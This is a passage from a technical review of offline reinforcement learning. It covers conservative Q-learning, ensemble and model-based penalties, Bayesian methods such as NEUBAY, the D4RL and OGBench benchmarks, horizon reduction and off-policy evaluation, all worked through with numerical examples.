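A policy tied to poor data tends to stay poor, even if the learner has a perfect value function. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with a single decision involving two controls. The best action is [0, 0], and an action's value falls with its squared distance from that point. The 10,000 logged actions are scattered around [2, 2]. With accurate values and α = 2.5, the TD3+BC formula gives λ = 0.25, and its objective is highest at [1.6, 1.6], which more data of the same kind would not change. That action has a value of −5.1, compared with −8 at the centre of the data and 0 for the best action.

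Keeping a policy close to the data can also preserve dangerous habits. If operators took an unsafe shortcut in 5% of cases and the reward doesn't penalise it, a method that only requires the policy to choose actions that operators took in similar situations may learn to take the shortcut every time, making the policy more dangerous than the operators.

One response to poor data is to loosen the constraint by raising Φ in BCQ, α in TD3+BC, or τ and β in IQL. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) proposes a relaxed version of the constraint in TD3+BC. Loosening the constraint also makes the learner rely more on its value estimates, which may be wrong. The right setting depends on the dataset, and practitioners usually find it by running several versions of the policy. Prediction error on held-out data, the standard check in supervised learning, is a poor substitute for these runs. In Emmons and colleagues'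 kitchen tests, settings with almost identical errors produced returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

The way in which the data are poor also matters. A log of bad routes may contain many good individual moves, which is why IQL could do well on AntMaze while staying with logged actions. If the good moves are missing, stitching logged moves together cannot supply them. On D4RL's datasets of random robot movements, Emmons and colleagues report average scores of 3 for cloning, 4 for RvS and 7 for TD3+BC. CQL, which penalises the values of untried actions instead of tying the policy to the log, did best, but its score of 10 is still very low.

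## How can value estimates be made pessimistic about untried actions?

BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC restrict the policy but do not directly correct the Q-function, which may still greatly overestimate the value of untried actions. Pessimistic methods lower these estimates during training, so the policy is less likely to choose those actions. With neural networks, these methods can only approximate the lower bounds required by the theory.

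### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added two terms to the loss that trains an ordinary Q-function. In each round, conservative Q-learning (CQL) looks for the Q-function that minimises

α ( E_μ[ Q(s, a) ] − E_β[ Q(s, a) ] ) + ½ E[ ( Q(s, a) − target )² ].

The states all come from the log. E_μ is an average over the actions that the current policy favours, and E_β is an average over the logged actions. The three parts of the loss do different jobs:

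- The squared term is the Bellman error, which ordinary Q-learning also minimises. It keeps the values of logged actions consistent with the logged rewards.
- The E_μ term pushes down the values of actions that the policy favours.
- The E_β term has a minus sign, so minimising the loss pushes up the values of logged actions. Without it, CQL would also lower the values of actions that the log covers well.

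The weight α controls the strength of both pushes. If the policy takes an action exactly as often as the log does, they cancel out. When the learner stores its values in a table, each update gives

Q(s, a) = target − α ( μ(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1 ).

Suppose a problem involves a single decision between actions A and B, and α = 0.1.

| Action | Share of the log | Share of the policy's choices | Change in value |
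|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | +0.06 |
| B | 10% | 60% | −0.50 |

The average value of the policy's choices falls by 0.28, while the average value of the logged choices stays the same. If B made up only 1% of the log, its value would fall by 5.9.

In practice, Kumar and colleagues usually let μ favour actions with high estimated values. The two added terms then become

α × ( log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the logged actions ),

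where the sum runs over all actions. The logarithm of this sum is close to the highest value in the state. If an untried action has a value of 10 and the only logged action has a value of 5, the bracket comes to about 5. If the values are the other way round, it comes to about 0.007. The penalty therefore acts mainly where an action outside the log looks better than the logged ones. It takes about 20 extra lines of code in a standard algorithm, and unlike BCQ it needs no model of the behaviour policy.

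### What CQL guarantees

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL does not overestimate the policy's expected value in any logged state if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error in the data. This holds with high probability for a fixed policy and values stored in a table. α can be smaller when there is more data.

The bound applies to the average over the policy's own actions, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high. In the example, A's value ends up 0.06 above its target. Dropping the upward push gives a lower bound for every action, again if α is large enough, but makes the estimates much more pessimistic.

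For simplicity, the proof also assumes that every action occurs in every logged state, so strictly it covers rare actions, not untried ones. It requires the policy to change slowly if it changes during training, so Kumar and colleagues train the policy at a lower learning rate than the Q-function. They extend the result to linear functions and to a simplified theory of neural networks, each with its own condition on α. They leave a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to future work, so an arbitrary α is not guaranteed to give a lower bound for those networks.

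To test the bound with real networks, Kumar and colleagues ran policies trained on three Hopper datasets and subtracted their actual returns from the predicted values. A negative difference means the prediction was pessimistic.

| Method | Medium and expert data | Mixed data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL without the upward push | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| BEAR | +66 | +1,399 | +4 |
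| Lowest of 2 Q-networks | +3.7 million | +15 million | +26 trillion |
| Lowest of 20 Q-networks | +24,000 | +2,500 | +885,000 |

CQL's value estimates were pessimistic on all three datasets, and the upward push made them much more accurate. These results are encouraging, but they all come from one simulated robot and don't replace the missing proof.

CQL is also a kind of policy constraint. Kumar and colleagues show that, in the tabular case, it maximises the return estimated from the log minus a penalty for departing from the logged action frequencies. Unlike BEAR, it also changes how the Q-function ranks actions. On expert Hopper data, BEAR's Q-function rated the best of a sample of random actions above the logged actions. The gap grew during training, and BEAR's policy eventually got worse. CQL's Q-function generally rated the logged actions higher, and its policy did not deteriorate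 in this way.

### How well CQL performed

On D4RL data from a single policy, CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods. It did much better than the alternatives on mixtures of random and expert data, scoring 111 on Hopper, where the best alternative scored 11, and 91 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, where the best alternative scored 3. In the medium-sized AntMaze tasks, it scored 61 and 54, while no other method in the comparison scored above 8. In the large mazes, it scored only 16 and 15, but the others scored 0.

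CQL also did well with very little Atari data. When Kumar and colleagues trained agents on a random 1% of the logs for the game Qbert, CQL scored 14,012 points and QR-DQN scored 384. With 10% of the logs, CQL scored highest on three of the five games, but REM did better on Seaquest and QR-DQN did better on Asterix.

Cloning also remained competitive on some tasks. In one, a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen, and the data combine human demonstrations with the actions of a policy that imitates them. Cloning scored 57 and CQL scored 39.

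### Taking the lowest of several estimates

Another way to lower the value of unfamiliar actions is to train several Q-networks and use their lowest estimate in the target. TD3 already does this with two networks. The networks start from different random weights but train on the same log. Their estimates tend to be similar for logged actions, because the data correct them all, and to differ for other actions. Taking the lowest estimate therefore reduces the value of unfamiliar actions most.

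Suppose the estimates for a logged action average 10, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the estimates for an untried action average 12, with a standard deviation of 2. If both sets of estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest estimates will on average be as follows.

| Number of networks | Logged action | Untried action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.94 | 10.87 |
| 10 | 9.85 | 8.92 |
| 100 | 9.75 | 6.98 |
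| 500 | 9.70 | 5.93 |

With two networks, the untried action still looks better in this example. Ten networks lower its estimated value enough to change that, but each further reduction takes many more. In the Hopper tests by Kumar and colleagues, even 20 networks left large overestimates.

An and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, found that the approach worked well with enough networks, but it needed 500 on Hopper. Their method, EDAC, reduced that to 50 by training the networks to respond differently to changes in the action. Greater disagreement between networks can make up for having fewer of them. If the standard deviation for the untried action in the example were 4 instead of 2, the lower of two estimates would average 9.74, which is below the logged action's 9.94.

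However, networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake. If they all estimate the untried action's value at 12, the lowest estimate is also 12, no matter how many networks there are.

### Practising in a learned model

Model-based methods use the log to train a model of the environment that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The model can then simulate trajectories, called rollouts, in which the policy learns by trial and error. However, the policy may learn to exploit the model's errors.

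Suppose a log shows a pump running at speeds from 1 to 5, with a reward equal to the speed. Above a speed of 7, the real pump jams and earns nothing. A model that continues the logged trend predicts a reward of 10 at a speed of 10, so the policy chooses that speed and jams the pump. Optimising the policy searches for inputs where the model predicts high rewards, so it easily finds errors like this.

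MOPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, discourages this by subtracting a multiple of the model's uncertainty from its predicted reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty.

A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several models and calculate the standard deviation of their predictions. For example, three models might predict rewards of 4.9, 5 and 5.1 for running the pump at speed 5, and 4, 10 and 16 for running it at speed 10.

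| Speed | Average prediction | Uncertainty | Penalised reward, λ = 1 | Penalised reward, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.08 | 4.92 | 4.84 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.90 | 5.10 | 0.20 |

The policy still jams the pump with λ = 1 but stays at the familiar speed with λ = 2. The result depends on a weight that somebody has to choose, as with α in CQL.

MOReL, published by Kidambi and colleagues in the same year, uses a threshold instead. If the uncertainty exceeds it, the rollout goes to a terminal state with a very low reward. With a threshold of 1, the policy would avoid speed 10 however high the predicted reward. A MOPO policy might pass briefly through unfamiliar states to reach a large reward, but a MOReL policy won't if the penalty is severe enough.

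Both methods fail if the uncertainty estimate is wrong. According to Prudencio and colleagues, penalties based on several models favour decisions that are consistent across the models. But if three models all wrongly predict a reward of 10 at speed 10, their measured uncertainty is zero, and neither method would stop the policy from jamming the pump. Such shared errors are most likely far from the data, where nothing in the log can correct a trend that the models share.

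Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between disagreement and prediction error in one test with HalfCheetah. But a policy trained to maximise the penalised reward will tend to find the exceptions, where the models' predictions are similar but too high.

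Errors can also build up during a rollout, because the model bases each prediction on the state it predicted before. An error that grows by 10% per step is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Many methods therefore limit rollouts to a few steps and use a Q-function to estimate the value of everything after that.

### The Bayesian alternative

CQL, MOPO and MOReL all treat poorly known actions as bad. In theory, this is like preparing for the worst environment that is consistent with the log. If M stands for a possible environment and J(π, M) for the policy's expected return in it, a conservative learner looks for the policy with the highest

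minimum over M of J(π, M).

A Bayesian learner gives each possible environment a probability based on the log and looks for the policy with the highest

average over M of J(π, M).

Suppose a learner must choose between two slot machines 100 times. The log shows that one gives a reward of 1 half the time, but contains no data on the other. The learner assigns equal probability to the unknown machine paying 90% of the time and 10% of the time.

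| Strategy | Unknown machine pays 90% | Unknown machine pays 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the known machine | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Try the unknown machine 10 times, then use the better one | 90 | 46 | 68 |

These figures ignore the small chance of misjudging the machine after ten tries. The conservative learner always uses the known machine, because in the worst case the other machine pays only 10%. The Bayesian learner risks losing 4 for the chance to gain 40. Ni and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar experiment, where their Bayesian agent did slightly worse than a strongly conservative one when the untried option was bad and clearly better when it was good.

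The Bayesian strategy requires a policy with memory, so that its choices can depend on earlier results in the episode even though its network weights stay fixed after training. The strategy also reintroduces trial and error at deployment. If each use of a machine were a patient's treatment, trying a bad treatment ten times would mean four fewer recoveries on average.

### A Bayesian method without penalties

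Earlier Bayesian-inspired methods often still relied on uncertainty penalties and short rollouts. Ni and colleagues designed NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", to work without penalties. Their paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). NEUBAY trains a policy as follows:

1. Train 100 models on the log, to represent a range of plausible environments.
2. Pick one model at random and a starting point from a logged trajectory, including everything that happened before that point.
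3. Run the policy in this model until the episode ends, or until the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the log.
4. Train the policy and its Q-function on a mixture of logged and simulated data, then repeat from step 2.

Each rollout uses only one model, so the policy must infer from experience which plausible environment it is in. When disagreement stops a rollout, NEUBAY uses its estimate of the value of continuing, whereas MOReL imposes a very low reward. *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, a blog post about this research, argues that stopping a rollout is therefore not a form of conservatism. But NEUBAY still limits how far the policy can train where the models are unreliable.

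Its rollouts are also unusually long. In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, a quarter of them lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Long rollouts reduce the effect of inflated Q-values. After H steps, the target is

r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r_{H−1} + γᴴ × (estimated value of what follows).

With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 in the final term adds 95 to the target after a 5-step rollout, but only 13 after 200 steps. The target for the longer rollout depends mainly on the model's predicted rewards, so the extra length helps only if the model stays accurate throughout. Ni and colleagues therefore use layer normalisation, which limits how much a predicted state can change in one step. Without it, predictions in their HalfCheetah test began to diverge after about ten steps.

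When Ni and colleagues lowered the disagreement threshold so that rollouts stopped earlier, the average score on D4RL's running robots fell from 80 to 23. The estimated values of the failed policies were far above their actual returns.

### Where NEUBAY won and lost

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets of simulated robots and compared it with a large number of other methods.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY's average score | Best competitor's average score |
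|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running robots, with narrower data | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, tasks for a robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (model-based methods only) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (model-based methods only) |

In the same D4RL comparison, CQL averaged 62, MOPO 70 and EDAC 76. NEUBAY is therefore competitive on these robots, although the best conservative method averaged higher on every benchmark.

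It had the highest score on seven datasets, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. On medium-quality Walker2d data, for example, it raised the best score from 95.5 to 106.4. But on medium-quality Hopper data, it scored 54, while the best conservative method scored 111.

Ni and colleagues expected NEUBAY to do best where the data contain few good actions. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. These results partly support the prediction, though even a Bayesian learner needs varied enough data to build useful models.

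They also tested NEUBAY with a MOPO-style penalty. On the D4RL running robots, a small penalty left the average score almost unchanged at 79.8, while a very large one reduced it to 57.4. On the medium-quality Hopper data, a well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. On AntMaze, even the smallest penalty reduced the average over four mazes from 43 to 5. So learning can succeed without an explicit penalty, but whether adding one helps depends heavily on the dataset.

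How much NEUBAY benefits from adapting to the environment after training is less clear. Without its memory, its average score fell from 80 to 76 on the D4RL running robots but rose from 65 to 67 on the NeoRL ones. Memory was essential only on AntMaze, where the average over four mazes fell from 43 to 1 without it. According to the blog post, the complexity of these robot tasks makes it hard to tell where adaptation occurs.

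Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by running the trained policies in the real test environment. This is common in the field, but it would not be safe in a hospital or factory.

Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back uncertainty penalties in safety-critical uses. According to the blog post, conservatism is likewise acceptable for policies that must work without further adaptation, and trying unseen actions may be unacceptable in healthcare. The case for the Bayesian approach is stronger where mistakes do little harm and the policy can keep learning. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes training policies to be adaptable for this setting.

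## How well do the methods perform, and does more data help?

Most published comparisons use simulated robots, because researchers can run each trained policy in the simulator and measure its return without endangering anyone. The two main benchmarks are D4RL, from 2020, and OGBench, from 2025.

### From D4RL to OGBench

D4RL made results on different tasks comparable by converting each policy's average return into a normalised score:

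score = 100 × (policy's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return).

If random actions earn 20 on a task, an expert earns 3,220 and the trained policy earns 1,620, the policy scores 50. A policy that does worse than random scores below 0, and one that beats the expert scores above 100. The score depends only on average return, so it doesn't reveal rare disasters.

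D4RL's logs are fairly small. According to *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026), the running-robot datasets hold about 1 million transitions from a medium or expert policy, 2 million from a mixture of the two, or 200,000 to 400,000 from a partly trained agent's history. Many D4RL tasks no longer distinguish good methods from each other. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the standard tasks as saturated since 2024. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) report in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that algorithms often score either zero or perfectly on the robot-hand tasks other than pen-turning. They recommend nine D4RL datasets that are still informative, including the three pen datasets and one large AntMaze. Researchers still report D4RL scores, but usually alongside results on OGBench.

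In OGBench, the agent must reach a given target state. According to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), the benchmark tests long-horizon reasoning, stitching, reaching unseen goals, learning from poor data, and control when outcomes depend on chance. In its mazes, "navigate" logs record a noisy expert travelling around, "stitch" logs contain only short segments that the learner must join, and "explore" logs contain very poor, highly varied movement. In its manipulation tasks, the logs record a scripted robot arm moving objects or pressing buttons without a final goal.

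For methods that maximise an ordinary reward, researchers fix one goal and add rewards for it to the log. The usual test has 50 tasks, with five goals in each of ten environments (*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, 2026). It leaves out the benchmark's other 185 tasks that don't use images. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) adds them to its test of a descendant of TD3+BC. The method averaged 40.6 on these additional tasks, and several stitching datasets and the larger cube tasks remained poorly solved or unsolved.

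Newer experiments also use much larger logs. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses 100 million transitions of a simulated humanoid walking through a giant maze.

### A thousand times more data

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, asked whether existing methods could solve hard tasks if they had enough data. They generated logs of up to 1 billion transitions, 1,000 times the usual size, for four tasks:

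- A robot arm rearranges eight cubes.
- A robot arm solves the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours, with 20 buttons.
- The arm solves the same puzzle with 24 buttons, which have about 17 million on-off patterns.
- A humanoid walks to a given place in a giant maze.

Park and colleagues made the conditions favourable by giving the learner exact positions instead of camera images and removing goals that might require it to generalise beyond the log. To check the data, they also trained the same methods on logs from the same scripts with two cubes or 16 buttons. Performance on these easier versions generally improved with more data, so poor coverage is unlikely to explain the failures on the harder ones.

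The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal after training on 100 million transitions. SAC+BC is a version of TD3+BC built on soft actor-critic. Contrastive RL learns which states tend to follow which actions, without bootstrapping. The last five methods listed shorten the horizon.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with a flow policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
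| IQL | 0 | 20 | 13 | 17 |
| Contrastive RL | 0 | 15 | 2 | 76 |
| SAC+BC | 0 | 19 | 14 | 36 |
| SAC+BC with multi-step targets | 0 | 71 | 21 | 91 |
| Hierarchical cloning | 26 | 6 | 4 | 27 |
| Hierarchical IQL | 8 | 9 | 9 | 76 |
| SHARSA | 36 | 96 | 64 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | 22 | 94 | 72 | 68 |

More data barely helped the standard methods on the puzzles. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC scored 17, 19, 19 and 16 as the log grew from 1 million to 1 billion transitions. It usually reached one of the five goals and never reached the other four. On the eight-cube task, all four standard methods scored 0 at every dataset size.

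Park and colleagues then tried nine changes to the standard methods, mostly using SAC+BC and the largest logs. The changes included transformers, more expressive policies, ten Q-networks instead of two, and five times as much training. One network had 591 million parameters, about 35 times the usual number, and took eight days to train. Some changes helped in the maze, but none helped as much across all the tasks as shortening the horizon.

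The methods with shorter horizons did benefit from more data, though mostly at the smaller log sizes. With 20 buttons, SHARSA's score rose from 0 at 1 million transitions to 95 at 10 million, then levelled off at 96. On the eight cubes it rose from 0 to 16 and then 36 as the log grew, but fell to 21 at 1 billion. One reason may be that training used the same number of updates for every log size, so each transition came up about 5,000 times on average in the smallest log and only five times in the largest.

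### Why long chains of estimates go wrong

Kumar and colleagues showed that bootstrapping passes errors back from step to step, so an error of e in each update can grow to as much as e / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.999, the value Park and colleagues used on the hard tasks, this is 1,000e. A multi-step target adds up n logged rewards before it uses an estimate. With n = 50, there is one estimate for every 50 steps, so the total error approaches e / (1 − γ⁵⁰), or about 20e. Ordinary supervised learning avoids this build-up because its targets come from the data instead of its own earlier estimates.

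To isolate the effect, Park and colleagues built a task called the combination lock, which has a row of up to 4,096 states and two actions. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. In the first state of the longest lock, the right action has a value of −4,095 and the wrong one −4,096, so a relative error of about 0.02% in estimating either value can reverse the choice.

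They trained DQN on this task with one-step and 64-step targets. Each version's log covered its own kind of target evenly, so missing data could not explain the results. As the lock grew longer, performance fell faster with one-step targets. Both versions matched their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones. Its errors also grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning rates helped little or not at all.

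This experiment is good evidence that errors accumulate, but the logs favored the 64-step version in one way. Every segment of its log contained only right actions or only wrong ones. Real logs mix the two, so a multi-step target underestimates the value of a good first action when bad actions follow it.

The results on the robot tasks also support this. With the same network size, multi-step targets raised SAC+BC's score from 19 to 71 on the task with 20 buttons and from 36 to 91 in the maze. Ni and colleagues' results are consistent with this too, since NEUBAY's scores collapsed when shorter rollouts made it rely more on estimated values.

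### Shortening the policy's horizon

Multi-step targets did not help on the eight-cube task. Park and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the policy, which has to learn which action to take now to reach a goal hundreds of steps away. In a hierarchical policy, a high-level policy chooses a nearby subgoal and a low-level policy chooses actions to reach it. This change alone raised cloning's score on the cubes from 0 to 26, without any value estimates.

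SHARSA combines a hierarchical policy with multi-step value estimates:

1. Train a high-level flow policy to predict which state a logged trajectory reached n steps later on its way to a goal, with n = 50 for the cubes and maze and 25 for the puzzles.
2. Train a low-level flow policy to copy the logged actions that led to that state.
3. Estimate the value of each subgoal from n logged rewards plus the value of what followed, using the average over logged behaviour instead of a maximum.
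4. When the policy runs, draw 32 subgoals from the high-level policy, pick the one with the highest value and let the low-level policy act.

The third step is a multi-step form of SARSA, an older algorithm that estimates the value of the behaviour policy. Double SHARSA also draws several low-level actions and picks the best.

Only these two variants achieved reasonable results on all four tasks. But SAC+BC with multi-step targets did better in the maze, and no method mastered all four tasks, even with 1 billion transitions. Using two levels shortens the chain, but errors can still build up over a long enough task. Park and colleagues left model-based methods for future work.

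### What a short horizon can miss

Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that a learner restricted to short segments may be unable to identify the best policy, even with unlimited data. They construct three small problems in which this happens. In two, the segments leave out the information needed to tell a good first decision from a bad one. In the third, short-term rewards favor the worse choice.

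As an example of this third case, suppose an operator decides ten times whether to service a machine. Skipping a service gives a reward of 1, and doing it gives 0. If the operator skips any service, the machine breaks down at the end, which subtracts 100 from the total reward.

| Policy | Reward over the ten decisions | Full return |
|---|---|---|
| Always skip | 10 | −90 |
| Never skip | 0 | 0 |

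A learner that counts only the rewards from the ten decisions will always skip, even with a larger log of the same segments. The loss grows without limit as the penalty for the breakdown increases.

This proof does not apply directly to SHARSA or to SAC+BC with multi-step targets. Both add an estimate of the rewards that come after the segment, while the learner in the proof ignores those rewards. If the recorded state shows whether the operator has skipped a service, a five-step target for always skipping is 5 for the first five rewards plus −95 for the rest, which gives the correct total of −90.

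A weaker form of the problem remains. Suppose the logged operators skipped 90% of services at random. After one careful decision, the next four would all be careful only once in 10,000 cases (0.1⁴). The five-step target for a careful decision therefore nearly always includes the breakdown too, and skipping looks better by about 1. One-step Q-learning could find the right answer if the log covered the careful choices, because the maximum in its target allows for better later decisions than the operators made.

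Park and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within short segments. Their logs probably come close to this, because the scripts moved fairly directly from one target to the next and the tasks had no delayed penalties. Nidadala and Guthi report no experiments and do not dispute the benchmark results. Their objection mainly limits how far those results generalise. If doctors in a medical log often chose quick relief that led to later harm, shortening the horizon could make the learned policy worse.

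### Values, policies and unfamiliar states

Park and others (2024) examined three possible bottlenecks in offline learning: estimating values, turning those values into a policy (policy extraction), and acting well in states that the policy meets only when it runs. They report that poor policy extraction and poor generalisation can limit how much a method gains from more data. Better value estimates alone would not fix either problem.

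Policy extraction matters because methods can use the same Q-function very differently. The 2024 study found that an objective like TD3+BC's improved more with scale than advantage-weighted regression, which IQL originally used. Park and colleagues therefore used the TD3+BC-like objective for IQL in their later experiments.

Later results support the emphasis on policy extraction, though the best procedure varies. Replacing SHARSA's simple value estimates with IQL's did not improve its performance. Replacing the way it picks subgoals with methods that follow the slope of the value function lowered performance, especially on the puzzles, where buttons are either on or off and so give no meaningful slope to follow. On D4RL, Jackson and colleagues replaced only the cloning term in ReBRAC, the predecessor of ReBRAC-v2, with IQL's advantage-weighted version. This improved results on six of nine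 datasets and worsened them on one.

The experiments with 1 billion transitions point to the horizon as a further obstacle, because it remained one even when Park and colleagues used more expressive policies and logs 100 times as large as those in the 2024 study. The experiments provide much less evidence about generalisation. For example, the two-cube test left out the goal of swapping the cubes because it required too much generalisation.

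### When copying does as well

Reward-based learning has the clearest advantage when the log contains useful behaviour but few complete solutions. OGBench's data is designed this way, and *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) describes a clone of it as a "behavioural prior" rather than a solution to any particular task. On a 20-button task with 100 million transitions, hierarchical cloning scored 6 and SHARSA scored 96. Both methods propose subgoals by copying the log, so most of the difference probably comes from SHARSA's use of values to choose among them.

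On the eight-cube task, the advantage was much less reliable. SHARSA beat hierarchical cloning by 36 to 26 with 100 million transitions but lost by 21 to 27 with 1 billion. Evidently, when a task is too hard for value estimates to be accurate, using them can make a good cloned policy worse.

Demonstrations of the task itself are better suited to cloning. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) contrasts OGBench with RoboMimic, a benchmark of robot-arm demonstrations. In one group of RoboMimic datasets, each dataset has 300 trajectories from two worse, two adequate and two better operators. Because the operators were all attempting the same task, a cloned policy can learn a complete solution, although it may also copy the weaker operators. CQL did worse than cloning on D4RL's pen task, which fits this pattern because part of that data also comes from human demonstrations.

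The choice of reward-based method also matters a great deal. Jackson and colleagues compared ten algorithms on their nine D4RL datasets, with the same procedure for choosing settings, and none did well on all nine. ReBRAC came first on five datasets and IQL on four, for at least some amounts of tuning. The three model-based methods, MOPO, MOReL and the related COMBO, failed to beat cloning on any dataset outside the running robots, regardless of the amount of tuning.

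## How can a policy be judged before it is ever run?

Benchmark researchers measure a policy's return by running it in a simulator. A hospital that has trained a policy on old records can't do this, so it has to estimate the policy's expected return, J(π), from decisions that other people made. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation.

Supervised models are easier to test than policies learned from logged data. The developers of an X-ray classifier can hold back some labelled images and count its mistakes on them, because each label gives the right answer whatever the classifier predicts. Patient records don't allow the same test of a treatment policy, because each record shows only what followed the treatment the doctor chose. If the policy would have chosen a different treatment, the record doesn't show the states or outcome that treatment would have led to.

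Held-back data can't directly score a policy's Q-function either. The obvious score is the squared temporal-difference error, the average over held-back transitions of

( Q(s, a) − r − γ Q(s′, π) )²,

where Q(s′, π) is the average value of the new policy's actions in the next state. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, split this score into two parts. One measures how far Q violates the Bellman equation, and the other measures how much the target r + γQ(s′, π) varies by chance. The second part can favour the wrong Q-function.

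Suppose a treatment leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. The good state then gives a reward of 10 and the bad state gives 0. Without discounting, two candidates score as follows.

| Candidate | Start | Good state | Bad state | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 5 | 10 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Wrong values | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The wrong values score better because they are closer together, so chance changes the target less. Removing the effect of chance from the score generally requires two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state, which logs from patients or robots rarely contain.

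### Reweighting whole trajectories

Importance sampling avoids Q-functions altogether. It gives more weight to logged trajectories that the new policy would be likely to produce:

estimate = average of [ w × return ],

where w is the product of π(a | s) / π_β(a | s) over all the steps of a trajectory. The method assumes that the behaviour policy's probabilities are known and that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the new policy might take. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning that it would be correct on average over many logs.

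An estimate from a single log can still be useless. Suppose an episode has 20 decisions, the new policy always picks one action in each state, and the logged policy picks that action half the time. On average, only one trajectory in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 agrees with the new policy throughout. That trajectory gets a weight of 1,048,576, and all others get 0.

If the new policy would earn 10 in every episode, a log of 10,000 trajectories gives an estimate of 0 about 99% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the log contains one trajectory that matches the new policy, and the estimate is about 1,049. A log would need about 105 million trajectories to contain 100 matches on average. If each episode had only one decision, about half the log would match. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, accordingly see importance sampling as limited to short problems,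 such as those with a single decision per case.

Two variants reduce the problem. Step-wise importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, so one trajectory in 32 is informative about the fifth reward. Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of trajectories, which keeps the estimate within the range of the logged returns. Kallus and Uehara (2019) count this stability as an advantage in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. But if only one trajectory matches the new policy's decisions, the estimate is that trajectory's return.

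Choosing a policy closer to the behaviour policy helps more. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, tested estimators on blends of a trained policy and the behaviour policy, and noted that a larger share of the behaviour policy tends to make evaluation easier. In the 20-decision example, an equal blend takes the new action 75% of the time, which reduces the variance of the weights from about a million to about 86. However, the blended policy may improve much less on the logged behaviour.

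### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) is fitted Q-iteration without the maximum. Each round fits a Q-function to the targets

r + γ Q(s′, π),

and the final estimate is the average of Q(s₀, π) over the logged starting states. FQE needs no behaviour probabilities and no matching trajectories, so its variance doesn't grow exponentially with the number of steps. It does need coverage of the new policy's actions and a network that can represent the targets.

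Without coverage, FQE can repeat the error that produced the bad policy. In the earlier one-state example, training assigned a value of 20 to the policy that always picks the untried action b. FQE with the same network also assigns it 20, although the policy earns 0. In preliminary tests, Liu, Zhao and colleagues also found that FQE often diverged on policies trained with conservative Q-learning.

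Another method is to run the policy in a learned model of the environment and record its return. The result depends on how accurate the model is in the states that the new policy visits.

### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimate starts with a Q-function and uses importance weights to correct its errors. For a single decision, the formula is

estimate = average of [ Q̂(s, π) + w × ( r − Q̂(s, a) ) ],

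where Q̂ is the estimated Q-function and w = π(a | s) / π_β(a | s). Suppose the new policy always gives a treatment worth 3, half the logged patients received it, and Q̂ wrongly values it at 5. Treated patients have a weight of 2 and an average error of −2, while untreated patients have a weight of 0. The average correction is 0.5 × 2 × (−2) = −2, which brings the estimate down to the correct 3.

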